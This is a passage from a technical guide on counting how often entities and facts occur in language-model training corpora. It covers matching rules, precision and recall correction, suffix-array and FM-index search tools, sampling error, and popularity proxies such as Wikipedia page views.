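This suggests that a model learns less from a pronoun than from a name. A count that includes every "he" and "the team" may better reflect how often the entity came up but be worse at predicting what the model knows. Analysts who have both kinds of mention should total them separately and see which total predicts better. The choice hardly matters for rare facts, since nearly all the relevant text uses names.

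The evidence is correlational, though. Text that repeats full names may also state facts more plainly, and the implicit group mixes pronouns with aliases. A stronger test, which the researchers suggest for future work, would replace implicit mentions with names and retrain the model.

### Pairs of entities that stand for a fact

Counting a fact is harder than counting an entity because people can state a fact in many ways. The usual shortcut is to count the places where both of its entities appear. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) counted a sentence as evidence that Boeing makes the 747 if it mentioned both the aircraft and the company. They allowed aliases, ignored capitalization and reduced words to their dictionary forms, which greatly improved matching.

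The rule also counts a sentence about Boeing delivering a 747 late, but misses "The company builds the 747 near Seattle". Because "Boeing" is an alias of the company, the words "Boeing 747" contain a name for each entity. Unless the software excludes overlapping names, it will count every mention of "Boeing 747" as a statement about who makes the aircraft.

A fact with a count of zero may still appear in the pretraining data. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to their models' multiple-choice answers, and the curve gave a 12% chance of a correct answer for facts with no matching sentences. They suggest that their simple matching missed some statements and that the models made educated guesses from related facts.

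A count of how often two terms appear together depends on the size of the window that must contain both, and a single sentence is a strict choice. Infini-gram allows up to 100 tokens between the terms by default, with a maximum of 1,000. For OLMo models, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted a pair only when both names appeared in the same training sequence, so that the model could process them together. A wider window finds more indirect statements but also more coincidences. Kandpal and colleagues, who used entity linking and whole documents, put the precision of their counts at about 60%.

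Counts for a pair can also be turned into a ratio, which depends on the choice of denominator. The share of documents mentioning Dante that also mention Florence is larger than the share of documents mentioning Florence that also mention Dante, because far more documents mention Florence. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) shows how much such choices matter by comparing several counts with how well a linear formula reproduces OLMo 3 7B's recall of different relations, such as a country and its capital. The correlation was 0.57 for how often the objects appeared, 0.46 for subject and object together, and 0.14 for the subjects alone, so an analyst who counted only subjects would have concluded that frequency hardly mattered.

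### Classifiers for concepts without a name

Some concepts have no fixed words to search for. A list of keywords can find much of the text about AI, but a story in which a machine deceives its makers may contain none of them. A classifier can instead label each document by whether it contains the concept, much as tagging software labels the objects in an image.

Gemini did this job for the LMEnt tests, and its prompt contained much of the definition of a mention. Under the prompt's rules, "the Wahhabi school of Saudi Arabia" did not count as a mention of Saudi Arabia, because the phrase refers to the school. That is reasonable for judging a search tool, but someone estimating how often Saudi Arabia appeared in a model's pretraining data would probably want to include it.

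Classifiers do badly on rare concepts. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains the concept, and a classifier finds 90% of these but wrongly accepts 1% of the others. In a million documents, it will find 90 of the 100 that contain the concept and wrongly accept 9,999 that don't, so fewer than 1% of its matches will be correct. One remedy is to run a broad word search first and apply the classifier only to the results. A much larger share of the matches will then be correct, but the classifier can't recover documents the word search missed.

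### Soft matching changes what a match is

Soft matching finds phrases that resemble the query. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches 1.4 trillion tokens this way, usually in under 0.3 seconds. It can find phrases that replace, add or omit words from the query, and it scores each result for similarity. The analyst sets the lowest score that counts as a match.

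For replacements, the tool represents each word by a list of numbers, called a vector, which is similar for words that appear in similar contexts. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the similarities between corresponding words, the score for the phrase is

1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

The score is slightly below the similarity of the worst-matching pair of words. For example, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, because "gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85. Each inserted or deleted word then multiplies the score by a number below 1, which is close to 1 for words that carry little information, such as "the".

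When Yoneda and colleagues searched for "olympics gold medalist", the results included these:

| Phrase | Similarity | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |
| paralympics gold medalist | 65.6% | 196 |

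The exact query finds only 0.7% of the occurrences of the four phrases about Olympic gold medallists. Soft matching finds the rest, but any cut-off that includes the ordinary British spelling also includes silver medallists. The 500 extra matches hardly affect the total here, but they would ruin a comparison between gold and silver.

Leaving words out can change the count just as much. "Importance of the machine learning" appears 103 times, while the more natural "importance of machine learning" appears 12,662 times.

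A soft count covers everything above a similarity cut-off, so analysts should report the cut-off with the count and keep it fixed across concepts. By default, SoftMatcha 2 lowers the cut-off until it finds enough results. This suits browsing, but two concepts may then be counted using different definitions of a match.

Whether a near match is correct also depends on the purpose. Yoneda and colleagues used the tool to find test questions that had leaked into training data. It flagged 36 questions that exact search had missed, and they confirmed 29 of them by hand. Eleven of these were the same problem with different numbers, such as two numbers that add up to 139 instead of 25. Such matches are useful when checking a maths test for leaks, but they would be errors in a count of how often a particular fact appears.

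The tool compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." to "United States". It does not replace a list of aliases.

### From matches to an estimated count

Every method so far makes two kinds of error, and an analyst can correct for both. Precision is the share of matches that really refer to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's real appearances that the search found. Then

estimated true count = matches × precision / recall.

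Suppose a search has 10,000 matches, a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5. About 6,000 matches are correct, and these are half of the real appearances, so the estimate is 12,000. In the Josh Allen excerpt, the three strings matched six places, of which four were correct, and missed two mentions. Precision and recall are both 4/6, so the estimate is six. The raw count was also six, but only because the two incorrect matches offset the two missed mentions.

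The correction matters most when precision or recall differs between concepts. Suppose a search finds 10,000 matches for each of two team names, with a recall of 0.8 for both. If precision is 0.97 for the distinctive name and 0.27 for the other, the corrected counts are 12,125 and 3,375.

To measure precision, an analyst draws a random sample of matches, reads each with some surrounding text and labels it correct or incorrect under a written rule. The sample should come from all the matches, since the first few hundred may come from one part of the corpus. The margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

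1.96 × √(precision × (1 − precision) / sample size).

With 200 labels and a precision of 0.6, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 of LMEnt's mentions by hand and found three errors. In one, the software had linked an outlaw called George Kilroy to a science-fiction story. The error rate in the sample was 2.7%, but with so few mentions checked, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. Ambiguous aliases need samples of their own, because average precision can be high even when one alias has very low precision.

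Recall is harder to measure because the cases the search missed are not among the matches. Reading random documents to find them rarely works. If a team appears in one document in 100,000, someone who reads a thousand documents will probably not find it.

One way to estimate recall is to run a more thorough method, such as entity linking with coreference resolution, on a small part of the corpus and measure what share of its correct mentions the simpler search also found. Another is to compare two searches. If "the Bills" finds 500 documents about the team and 400 of them also contain "Buffalo Bills", the full name has an estimated recall of 0.8. This is probably too high, because an article that uses the short name usually gives the full one too, and neither search finds documents that use only "Buffalo".

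Recall also depends on whether the unit being counted is the mention or the document. A search for "Buffalo Bills" finds only one of the six mentions in the Josh Allen excerpt, but that is enough to find the document. An analyst who needs only document frequency can often use a much simpler search than one who wants every mention.

Most of the uncertainty in the final estimate often comes from recall. If precision is between 0.53 and 0.67 and recall is between 0.4 and 0.6, then 10,000 matches could represent about 8,800 to 16,800 real appearances. This range is narrow enough to separate concepts whose counts differ tenfold, but not to rank two whose counts differ by half.

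## Counting across trillions of tokens

After choosing which strings to look for, an analyst has to find them in terabytes of text. OLMo 3's base training data, for example, fills 27 terabytes. A drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second takes about an hour to read it all, which is acceptable for one search. But searching for 2,000 entities with five names each, one name at a time, would take more than a year.

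An analyst can avoid this by searching for all the names in a single pass, or by using an index, a data structure that takes a long time to build but makes every later search fast. Most studies use an index, often one that someone else built.

### Why a table of every phrase is too big

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, so "the cat" is a 2-gram if each word is one token. The obvious index, a table of every n-gram in the corpus with its count, has far more rows than the corpus has tokens. For example, "the cat sat on the cat mat" has seven words but 28 n-grams, from seven single words and six pairs up to the whole sequence. Only "the", "cat" and "the cat" appear twice, so the table needs 25 rows for seven words.

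A document of L tokens has L(L + 1)/2 n-grams, or about 368,000 for a document of 857 tokens, the average length in the corpora behind the search engine infini-gram. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Infini-gram* that these corpora, which total five trillion tokens, contain at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams.

Limiting the table to short phrases doesn't shrink it enough, since the 5-grams of a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would still take up 28 terabytes. Older tables also dropped rare n-grams to save space, but that makes them poorly suited to frequency research, which is usually about rare names.

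Elazar and colleagues shrink such tables by hashing. A hash function assigns each n-gram to one of a fixed number of slots, and the table keeps one count per slot. Different n-grams sometimes share a slot, which adds their counts together. Elazar and colleagues used the method to list the most common 10-grams in a corpus, where this does little harm. But if a poet's name occurs 12 times and shares a slot with a phrase that occurs 5,000 times, the poet's count in the table would be 5,012.

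### Suffix arrays

A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. Infini-gram sorts all the suffixes of the corpus once, which puts every occurrence of a phrase in one unbroken block. Here is the example sentence with its suffixes in alphabetical order. An end marker closes the text and sorts before every word.

| Row | Suffix | Starts at word | Word just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
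| 1 | (end) | 8 | mat |
| 2 | cat mat (end) | 6 | the |
| 3 | cat sat on the cat mat (end) | 2 | the |
| 4 | mat (end) | 7 | cat |
| 5 | on the cat mat (end) | 4 | sat |
| 6 | sat on the cat mat (end) | 3 | cat |
| 7 | the cat mat (end) | 5 | on |
| 8 | the cat sat on the cat mat (end) | 1 | (end) |

The suffix array is the third column: 8, 6, 2, 7, 4, 3, 5, 1. The software doesn't need to store the suffixes, because it can read each one from the original text.

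To count "the cat", it finds where the block starts and where it stops. Both are binary searches, which halve the remaining rows at each step:

1. To find the start, look at row 4. "mat" sorts before "the cat", so the block must start lower down. Row 6, "sat", also sorts before it. Row 7 begins with "the cat", so the block starts at row 7.
2. To find the first row after the block, search the same way for the first suffix that sorts after everything beginning with "the cat". There isn't one, so the answer is row 9, just past the end.
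3. Subtract: 9 − 7 = 2 occurrences.

This works at scale because each step halves the rows left to search. Doubling the corpus adds only one step, and searching a trillion rows takes about 40.

Infini-gram uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its position, so its index of RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built that index in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase takes just under 20 milliseconds on average, and a 1,000-token phrase takes no longer than a two-token one, because nearly all the time is spent fetching data from disk.

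Indexes are getting much faster to build. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) describes a program that does the sorting on a graphics processor and indexed the Pile in 37 minutes on a single server. Its counts matched infini-gram's in every test. This is also reassuring about infini-gram, because infini-gram's build process cuts some comparisons between suffixes short and could in principle leave long, nearly identical passages in the wrong order.

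Because the rows are sorted, neighbouring matches continue in similar ways. The first 200 matches for "Buffalo" may nearly all have the same next word, and many may come from copies of one page. An analyst who samples matches to measure precision should therefore pick row numbers at random from the whole block.

### FM-indexes

A suffix array is several times the size of the text it indexes. An FM-index is less than half the size of the text and doesn't need a separate copy of the text.

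It relies on the last column of the table above, which lists the word before each suffix: mat, the, the, cat, sat, cat, on, (end). This list is the Burrows–Wheeler transform of the sentence. It contains the same words in a new order, but copies of a word appear in the same relative order in this column as they do at the start of the sorted suffixes. The first "the" in the column is therefore the one that begins row 7, and the second is the one that begins row 8.

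This makes it possible to search for a phrase backwards, starting from its last word. For "the cat":

1. Find the suffixes that begin with "cat". Only one entry, the end marker, sorts before "cat", and there are two copies of "cat", so the block is rows 2 and 3.
2. See which of these rows have "the" just before them. To get the new block, use

first row = entries that sort before "the" + copies of "the" in the last column above the current block + 1

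last row = entries that sort before "the" + copies of "the" in the last column down to the end of the current block.

Six entries sort before "the". No copies of "the" appear above row 2, and two appear up to and including row 3, so the new block runs from row 6 + 0 + 1 = 7 to row 6 + 2 = 8. This gives two occurrences, as before, without reading the suffixes. For a longer phrase, the search repeats the second step for each extra word.

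In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine this way, using the bytes of the text instead of words. They compress the transformed text by giving common characters shorter codes, and they keep only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. When the software needs a missing entry, it steps backwards through the text until it reaches a stored one. The resulting index is 44% of the size of the corpus.

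Xu and colleagues report that infini-gram mini's index is 7% of the size of a standard suffix array index, but they are comparing it with one built on bytes, which takes about six times the space of the text. Infini-gram's index is smaller than that because it is built on tokens. For the Pile, 383 billion tokens at 7 bytes each come to 2.7 terabytes, against 0.59 terabytes for infini-gram mini. Infini-gram mini's index is therefore between four and five times smaller than infini-gram's.

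Infini-gram mini indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine, and estimates that 75 machines could do it in 19 hours. Indexing the 27 terabytes of OLMo 3 data on one machine would take about a month at the same speed, and would need 12 terabytes of disk.

The drawback is slower searching. Each character in a query adds a step, so a query of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, while one of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus. Names are short, so the delay hardly matters when searching for them.

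Searching by character also changes what the count includes. Infini-gram mini avoids infini-gram's problems with spaces and token boundaries, so it matches "Buffalo" after a quotation mark as well as in mid-sentence. But a search for "Rome" also matches the first four letters of "Romeo". An analyst who notices this overlap can subtract the count for "Romeo".

### Inverted indexes

An inverted index works like the index of a book. For each word it lists the documents that contain it. For the earlier three-document corpus about Dante and Florence, part of it would be:

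- Dante: A, B
- Florence: A, B, C
- Ravenna: B

The length of each word's list is its document frequency. The query "Dante AND Florence" returns documents A and B, which appear on both lists, while "Dante AND NOT Ravenna" returns only A. To support phrase searches, the index must also record each word's position in the document.

What's In My Big Data, the platform from Elazar and colleagues, searches with Elasticsearch, which uses an inverted index. An inverted index suits questions about documents, such as how many mention both a country and its capital. A suffix array is awkward for these questions because it returns positions in the corpus. The software then has to look up the document for each position and discard repeats, which is slow for a name with millions of matches.

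The lists in an inverted index grow with the corpus, so searches take longer. Yoneda and colleagues found that inverted indexes don't scale well to trillions of tokens for this reason, and built their soft search on a suffix array instead. Their suffix array needs only one disk access for each exact lookup and answers nearly all of these lookups in 0.34 milliseconds, but it takes up 21.6 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens, about twice what infini-gram would use.

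| Index | Counts most easily | Size for the Pile (1.3 TB of text) | Time for one count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | Occurrences of a token sequence | 2.7 TB | About 20 milliseconds |
| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | Occurrences of a character string | 0.59 TB | Up to 0.4 seconds for a short name |
| Inverted index (What's In My Big Data) | Documents, including AND, OR and NOT | About 2.6 TB | Rises with the size of the corpus |

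### Public services in late 2026

Few analysts need to build any of this. In September 2026 Nik Khah reported getting counts from infini-gram's public indexes of OLMo-mix-1124 and the Pile in about thirty milliseconds each, without an access key. *Who Put the I in AI?*, also from September 2026, used the indexes of the Pile and Dolma 1.7.

infini-gram's documentation lists 13 indexes. They cover OLMo 2's training data, Dolma, DCLM-baseline, RedPajama, C4 and the Pile, but not OLMo 3, so anyone studying the newest OLMo models has to build an index or count in a sample. The list for infini-gram mini has ten: seven monthly Common Crawl collections from January to July 2025, DCLM-baseline, and the training and validation parts of the Pile. These can also be downloaded, and the one for the Pile fits on an ordinary external drive.

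*Infini-News* (2026) describes indexes of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl. The interface can limit a search to particular years, which helps date when a name became common. The indexes keep duplicates on purpose, so widely reprinted stories raise the counts.

Researchers may count in the wrong corpus because its index is easy to access. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used the public What's In My Big Data index of Dolma 1.7 and listed that corpus as OLMo 2's pretraining data, but OLMo 2 was trained on OLMo-mix-1124. *Who Put the I in AI?* made the same substitution but disclosed it and called its OLMo 2 rates approximate. Plain string counts don't require this substitution, because infini-gram has an index of OLMo-mix-1124.

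Services also change. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024), the developers gave nine days' notice before retiring the Dolma 1.6 index, and they renamed a field required in every query. Researchers who want reproducible counts should save the index name, the date and the raw responses.

### Starting from what the model wrote

All of these tools need a query, whereas OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer and finds the parts that appear word for word in the training data. They built it on infini-gram and made it available for three OLMo models. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, midtraining and post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length.

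The search is fast because, in a sorted list of suffixes, the one that shares the longest opening with a phrase is always next to where the phrase would go. Suppose a model writes "the cat sat down" and the corpus is the example sentence. The phrase doesn't occur, but it would go between row 7, "the cat mat", and row 8, "the cat sat on". Row 8 shares three words with it, so "the cat sat" is the longest match. One search finds the longest match from a given position, and OLMoTrace searches from every position in the answer in parallel.

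The tool then keeps the matches that are least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are, and shows up to ten documents for each. In one example, OLMo had written that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool led to web pages containing those words. Analysts can use it to find phrasings they would never have thought to search for, and then count those properly. The number of documents it displays is not a count, because of the limit of ten. The developers also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

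OLMoTrace describes the infini-gram indexes named after finished OLMo 2 assistants, which cover midtraining and post-training data as well as pretraining data. Counts from infini-gram indexes can be added and subtracted if the indexes use the same tokenizer. So if a poet has 120 mentions in the index for the 32-billion-parameter assistant and 112 in the index for OLMo-mix-1124, the pretraining data, the other eight come from midtraining or post-training. But the developers left midtraining sources out of the assistant's index if they were already in the pretraining data. If the model trained on the poet's web pages again during midtraining, neither index counts the repeat.

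### Counting by training batch

To track how often a model has seen a term by each checkpoint, an analyst has to count occurrences by training batch, a set of fixed-length token sequences. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* introduced Batch Search, a tool that goes through the batches in order and records every occurrence of each term in a given list. Adding up a term's occurrences through a given training step gives the exposure of the checkpoint saved at that step.

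The researchers searched about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. This gave them counts for eight OLMo checkpoints, the first at 41 billion tokens and the last at the end of training. The method requires a complete list of terms at the start. If someone later remembers an alias, they have to search all the batches again, whereas with an index they could look up the count in milliseconds.

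Batch counts also treat two terms as co-occurring only if they fall in the same sequence, while What's In My Big Data accepts any two terms in the same document. The researchers plotted batch counts against document counts and found a correlation of 0.99 and a best-fit slope of 0.94. Document counts therefore ran slightly higher, because many documents are longer than a sequence.

Cutting a document into sequences can separate two names that appear close together. If the cuts fall at random points and each sequence is L tokens long, names d tokens apart (with d less than L) land in different sequences with probability d/L. For names 100 tokens apart and sequences of 2,048 tokens, that probability is about 5%. Names L or more tokens apart always land in different sequences.

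The average difference is small enough that document counts should be adequate for anyone who only needs the final checkpoint. The researchers used them for GPT-J, whose batches they couldn't reconstruct. The 6% loss is an average, though, and pairs found mostly in books lose far more. Batch counts can also be too high, because two names from unrelated documents may count as a pair when a training sequence contains several short documents.

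### Counting in a random sample

Sampling takes the least computation when a corpus has no public index, and it is sometimes the only option when the counting method is slow. If an analyst draws 1% of the documents at random and finds 25 mentions of a name, the estimate for the whole corpus is 25 × 100 = 2,500 mentions.

If the mentions are independent of each other, the typical error in the 25 is its square root, 5, so the estimate is off by about 20%, or 500 either way. The 95% range is roughly 1,600 to 3,700. In general,

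relative error ≈ 1/√(number of hits),

so an error of 10% takes 100 hits and an error of 5% takes 400. What matters is the number of hits, however large or small the sample is as a share of the corpus.

Mentions are rarely independent, because a document that names someone once tends to do so again. If document i in the sample has hᵢ hits, a better estimate is

relative error ≈ √(Σhᵢ²) / Σhᵢ.

With 25 hits in 25 documents, this gives 20% again. With five hits in each of five documents it gives 45%, and with 21 hits in one document and one in each of four others, 84%. In the last case, the estimate depends mostly on whether the sample happened to include one document, such as a biography. Counting documents instead of mentions makes the result much less sensitive to a single long text.

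Finding no hits in a sample also limits how common a name is likely to be, but only loosely. A name with 50 mentions in 50 different documents has a 61% chance of being missing from a 1% sample. By a common rule of thumb, zero hits rules out an expected count above about three at 95% confidence, which here means more than about 300 mentions in the full corpus.

Small samples are useless for counting rare concepts. Infini-gram has an index of a 9-billion-token sample of Dolma, about 1/330 of the full corpus. A name needs about 8,000 mentions in Dolma for the error of its count in that sample to fall to 20%. Slow methods are limited to even smaller samples. The 3.6 billion tokens that the LMEnt software processed would be 0.06% of OLMo 3's pretraining mix. In a sample of that size, the 25 hits needed for a 20% error would correspond to about 41,000 mentions in the full mix.

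The sample must also be random. Corpora often store each source in its own files, so the first 1% may be all code or all scientific papers. Drawing documents from every file is safer.

### Wrong counts that look right

When a search tool fails, it often returns a plausible number, usually zero. An offline index, a rate-limit block and a badly formed query can all look the same as a phrase that never occurs. Nik Khah therefore began every batch of queries with a phrase known to be in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", and discarded the batch if that phrase returned zero. infini-gram's responses also have a separate error field, which a script should check before reading the count.

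The test phrase should be as similar as possible to the real queries. A phrase without an apostrophe can't reveal that a curly apostrophe is causing zero counts for other queries. To avoid those false zeros, *Who Put the I in AI?* searched for both straight and curly apostrophes and added the counts.

False zeros distort results most when a study multiplies or divides counts. Jia and colleagues scored diagnoses by multiplying co-occurrence ratios, after adding 0.001 to each count to avoid multiplying by zero. If a failed query returned zero instead of a true count of 100, that diagnosis's score would fall by a factor of 100,000, too much for the patient's other details to offset.

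Queries that combine terms can fail in less obvious ways. Infini-gram counts a pair only when both terms fall within a set window, so it can miss terms that are far apart. An analyst can test whether this matters by running the same pairs at 100 tokens (the default), 300 and 1,000 (the maximum). If the ranking of the pairs changes, the conclusion depends on the window. Infini-gram also applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so "Florence OR Dante AND Ravenna" matches only places where Ravenna appears near Florence or Dante. Under the usual convention, every mention of Florence would count.

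Infini-gram automatically estimates the counts for AND queries that contain common terms. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks only a random 50,000 of them. According to its documentation, this can produce a count of zero for "birds AND oil", two words that must appear together thousands of times. Suppose each word has 5 million matches and the service samples both separately. It then keeps 1% of each, so a given pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept. If there were 8,000 real pairs, an average of 0.8 would remain, and the result would be zero about 45% of the time.

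The response marks such counts as approximate, but a script that saves only the number loses that label. In this example, raising the limit to its maximum of 500,000 would keep 1 pair in 100, leaving about 80. Jia and colleagues used that limit, so their counts above it are also estimates. For two very common words, an inverted index or a batch count is more reliable. Counts of single phrases are always exact.

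However, an exact count includes only identical copies of the query string. Longer queries are more likely to miss copies of a text, because one difference in punctuation or layout breaks the match. Nik Khah extended twelve passages from novels one word at a time, from six words to 40. Most kept a steady count, but a few lost about nine-tenths of their matches after the 25th word, and one had none left by the tenth word. Paragraphs of 140 words typically returned zero, even though the corpus contained many copies of the books. Plotting the count against query length, as Nik Khah did, shows where formatting differences make the count an unreliable measure of how many copies the corpus contains.

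Rewording has a similar effect. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after someone renamed its variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. Renaming broke longer snippets into short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

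The number of exact matches for a string is a lower limit on how often an idea appears in a model's training data, provided that the string has only one meaning and the model trained on everything in the index. The size of the undercount depends on the concept. People who mention Luxembourg nearly always write "Luxembourg", but they can explain how vaccines work in thousands of ways, so a count of any one sentence will miss almost all of those explanations.

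## Estimating frequency when the training data are secret

When the training data are secret, researchers can either count how often a concept appears in another corpus or measure some other quantity as a proxy for its frequency.

Some proxies for frequency come from outside the model, such as a search engine's page count for a phrase, the phrase's count in a published n-gram table, or the number of people who read a Wikipedia article. Others come from the model itself, such as the probability it assigns to a name, its answer when asked how popular something is, or its internal representations of facts.

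### Search-engine counts

Linguists used search engines to estimate frequencies long before large language models existed, because their corpora were too small. The British National Corpus, for example, has 100 million words, and many reasonable phrases never occur in it.

Keller and Lapata (2003), in *Using the Web to Obtain Frequencies for Unseen Bigrams*, tested whether the web could be used to estimate the frequency of word pairs missing from a corpus. They chose 540 two-word combinations, such as "guilty verdict" and "fulfill obligation", half of which were missing from the British National Corpus. They searched AltaVista and Google for the grammatical forms of each combination, such as "fulfilled the obligation", and added up the numbers of matching pages.

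On logarithmic scales, the web counts had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 with the counts from the British corpus. Keller and Lapata also compared both with counts from 350 million words of American news. The web counts correlated with the news counts (0.66 to 0.79) about as strongly as the British counts did (0.67 to 0.81). Of the 90 noun pairs missing from the British corpus, 82 were also missing from the news corpus, but only five were missing from Google.

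The counts included many false matches. Search engines ignored punctuation, so "hungry prey" matched a page where one sentence ended in "hungry" and the next began with "Prey". Google also returned some pages that didn't contain the phrase, because another site had used it in a link to them.

*Googleology is Bad Science* (Kilgarriff, 2007) argued that researchers should stop relying on search engine page counts. When Kilgarriff repeated 30 queries a day later, nine counts had changed by more than 10%, and six by a factor of two. Search companies spread queries over many computers, which hold different data at different stages of updating. Each company also handles spam and duplicates in its own way. For the German word "Stirn" (forehead), six Google searches with different settings returned between 620,000 and 3.38 million pages. Kilgarriff wanted academics to download and index large parts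 of the web themselves, as the builders of today's open corpora and search tools have since done.

Later tests found similar problems. Eu, in *Testing search engine frequencies*, found that counts from Google and Yahoo were reasonably consistent most of the time but occasionally shifted by a large amount. Davis (2015), in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*, searched Google for "it is you who are mad". The first page reported about 2,840,000 results, but Google returned only 40. Eighteen days later, Google reported about 119,000 results and returned 28.

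Even a stable count would describe the live web on the day of the search, not the older, filtered pages that developers train on.

Search counts can still separate items whose frequencies differ enormously. *Speak, Memory* (2023) used them to study which books GPT-4 knew. The researchers searched for ten passages of ten words from each book and averaged the number of results. The first Harry Potter book averaged 3,074 results, *The Hunger Games* 92 and *A Game of Thrones* 41. Among books published before 1928, GPT-4 was better at filling in a missing name in passages from books with higher averages.

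A twofold error hardly matters when books differ this much, but a single error like the one Davis found would ruin an average over ten passages. The median is safer, and an analyst can also check how many results the search engine actually returns.

### Tables of n-grams

A published table of n-grams at least gives the same count every time. The best-known table comes from Google Books. Crystal (2010) described its launch, which let anyone type in words and see how their use had changed between 1800 and 2000.

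Such a table is good enough to show that one ordinary word is much more common than another, but it is less useful for names. Books cover different topics from web pages, rare names may be missing, and a poet who became known in 2015 has no entry in data that end in 2000.

### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia page views are now the usual proxy for an entity's fame. They are free, cover millions of subjects, and don't depend on any one model's training data. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) chose them for this last reason in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, which compares 22 models from different developers. They followed PopQA, an earlier question set that made the practice standard, and found a Wikipedia page for 99.3% of their correct answers.

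Readership can understate or overstate exposure. A medieval theologian may appear in thousands of scholarly works but have few readers on Wikipedia. An actor in a new television series may have a million readers in a month, before much has been written about them.

The correlation between page views and counts depends on which entities a study includes and where it counts them. In their work on updating models' knowledge, Zhang and colleagues counted names in 200,000 Wikipedia articles and found a Spearman correlation of 0.35 with page views for 2024. Their own measure of popularity, the number of verified facts that point to an entity, had a slightly lower correlation with the counts, at 0.31. But the articles contained only about 100 million tokens, so many entities must have had just a few mentions, and chance differences in such small counts lower the correlation.

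*The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much higher correlation, 0.81, between a popularity score for 525 concepts and their counts in the Pile. But some of the numbers look wrong. "Dark Souls (video game)" has a count of 49 and a popularity score of 27, both implausibly low for a best-selling game. The researchers may have searched for the full title, including the words in brackets, which people rarely write. If the popularity score also came from a little-used version of the title, both measures would be too low for the same reason, which would raise the correlation.

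Some studies combine several signals. *KGHaluBench* uses an entity's page views, the number of external databases that list it, and other signals. This may measure general prominence better, but nobody can convert the result into a number of mentions.

### Testing page views and model judgements against real counts

Mozafari and colleagues tested both families of proxy on OLMo 3, using 2,000 entities from Wikidata. They randomly sampled 5,000 entities from each of five categories (people, places, organizations, works of art and products), then kept the 200 with the most exposure and the 200 with the least in each category.

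They compared exposure with three signals:

- **Page views**, added up from July 2015, when the records begin, to December 2024, when the training data end. Later views could mislead, since interest in a subject such as Greenland may rise after the model's training data were collected.
- **Direct scores.** They asked the model to rate an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, three times, and took the average.
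- **Pairwise judgements.** They asked the model which of two entities was more popular, three times, and took the majority answer.

To turn the pairwise answers into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a score such that

chance that A beats B = score of A / (score of A + score of B).

An entity with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four. The table gives each signal's Spearman correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types.

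| Signal | All 2,000 | Least exposure | Most exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.755 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Direct scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise judgements, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Direct scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Pairwise judgements, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that exposure and page views are strongly related, and that the models' judgements follow exposure more closely than they follow page views.

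To see how much of the first conclusion could come from the gap between the two groups, suppose a signal could tell which group an entity belonged to but ordered the entities within each group at random. Among the 400 entities of one type, the low group would have an average rank of 100.5 and the high group 300.5, each 100 away from the overall average. The variance between the groups would be 100² = 10,000, and the total variance of the ranks from 1 to 400 is (400² − 1)/12, or about 13,333. The expected correlation is the ratio of these variances, 0.75.

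So a signal that could only separate very common entities from very rare ones would score about the same as page views (0.755). The best of the model's judgements scored only a little higher, at 0.795.

The correlation across all 5,000 entities of a type would probably have been much lower. If the logarithms of exposure and page views both followed bell curves, a correlation of about 0.5 in the full sample would produce 0.75 in the top and bottom 4%. An analyst whose entities cover the whole range should expect a correlation nearer to 0.5.

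Page views are a poor guide to exposure among the rarest entities. Their correlation with exposure was 0.003 for people and −0.02 for places, though it reached 0.27 for products. The narrow range of counts explains some of this weakness, but the 32B model's pairwise judgements reached a correlation of 0.31 on the same entities, so differences in exposure were still partly detectable. For people, the correlation for these judgements was only 0.14.

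The second conclusion needs the correlation between the judgements and page views, which is missing from the results, but the other two correlations limit what it could be. If J stands for the judgements, P for page views and E for exposure, it must lie in the range

r(J,P) = r(J,E) × r(P,E) ± √((1 − r(J,E)²) × (1 − r(P,E)²)).

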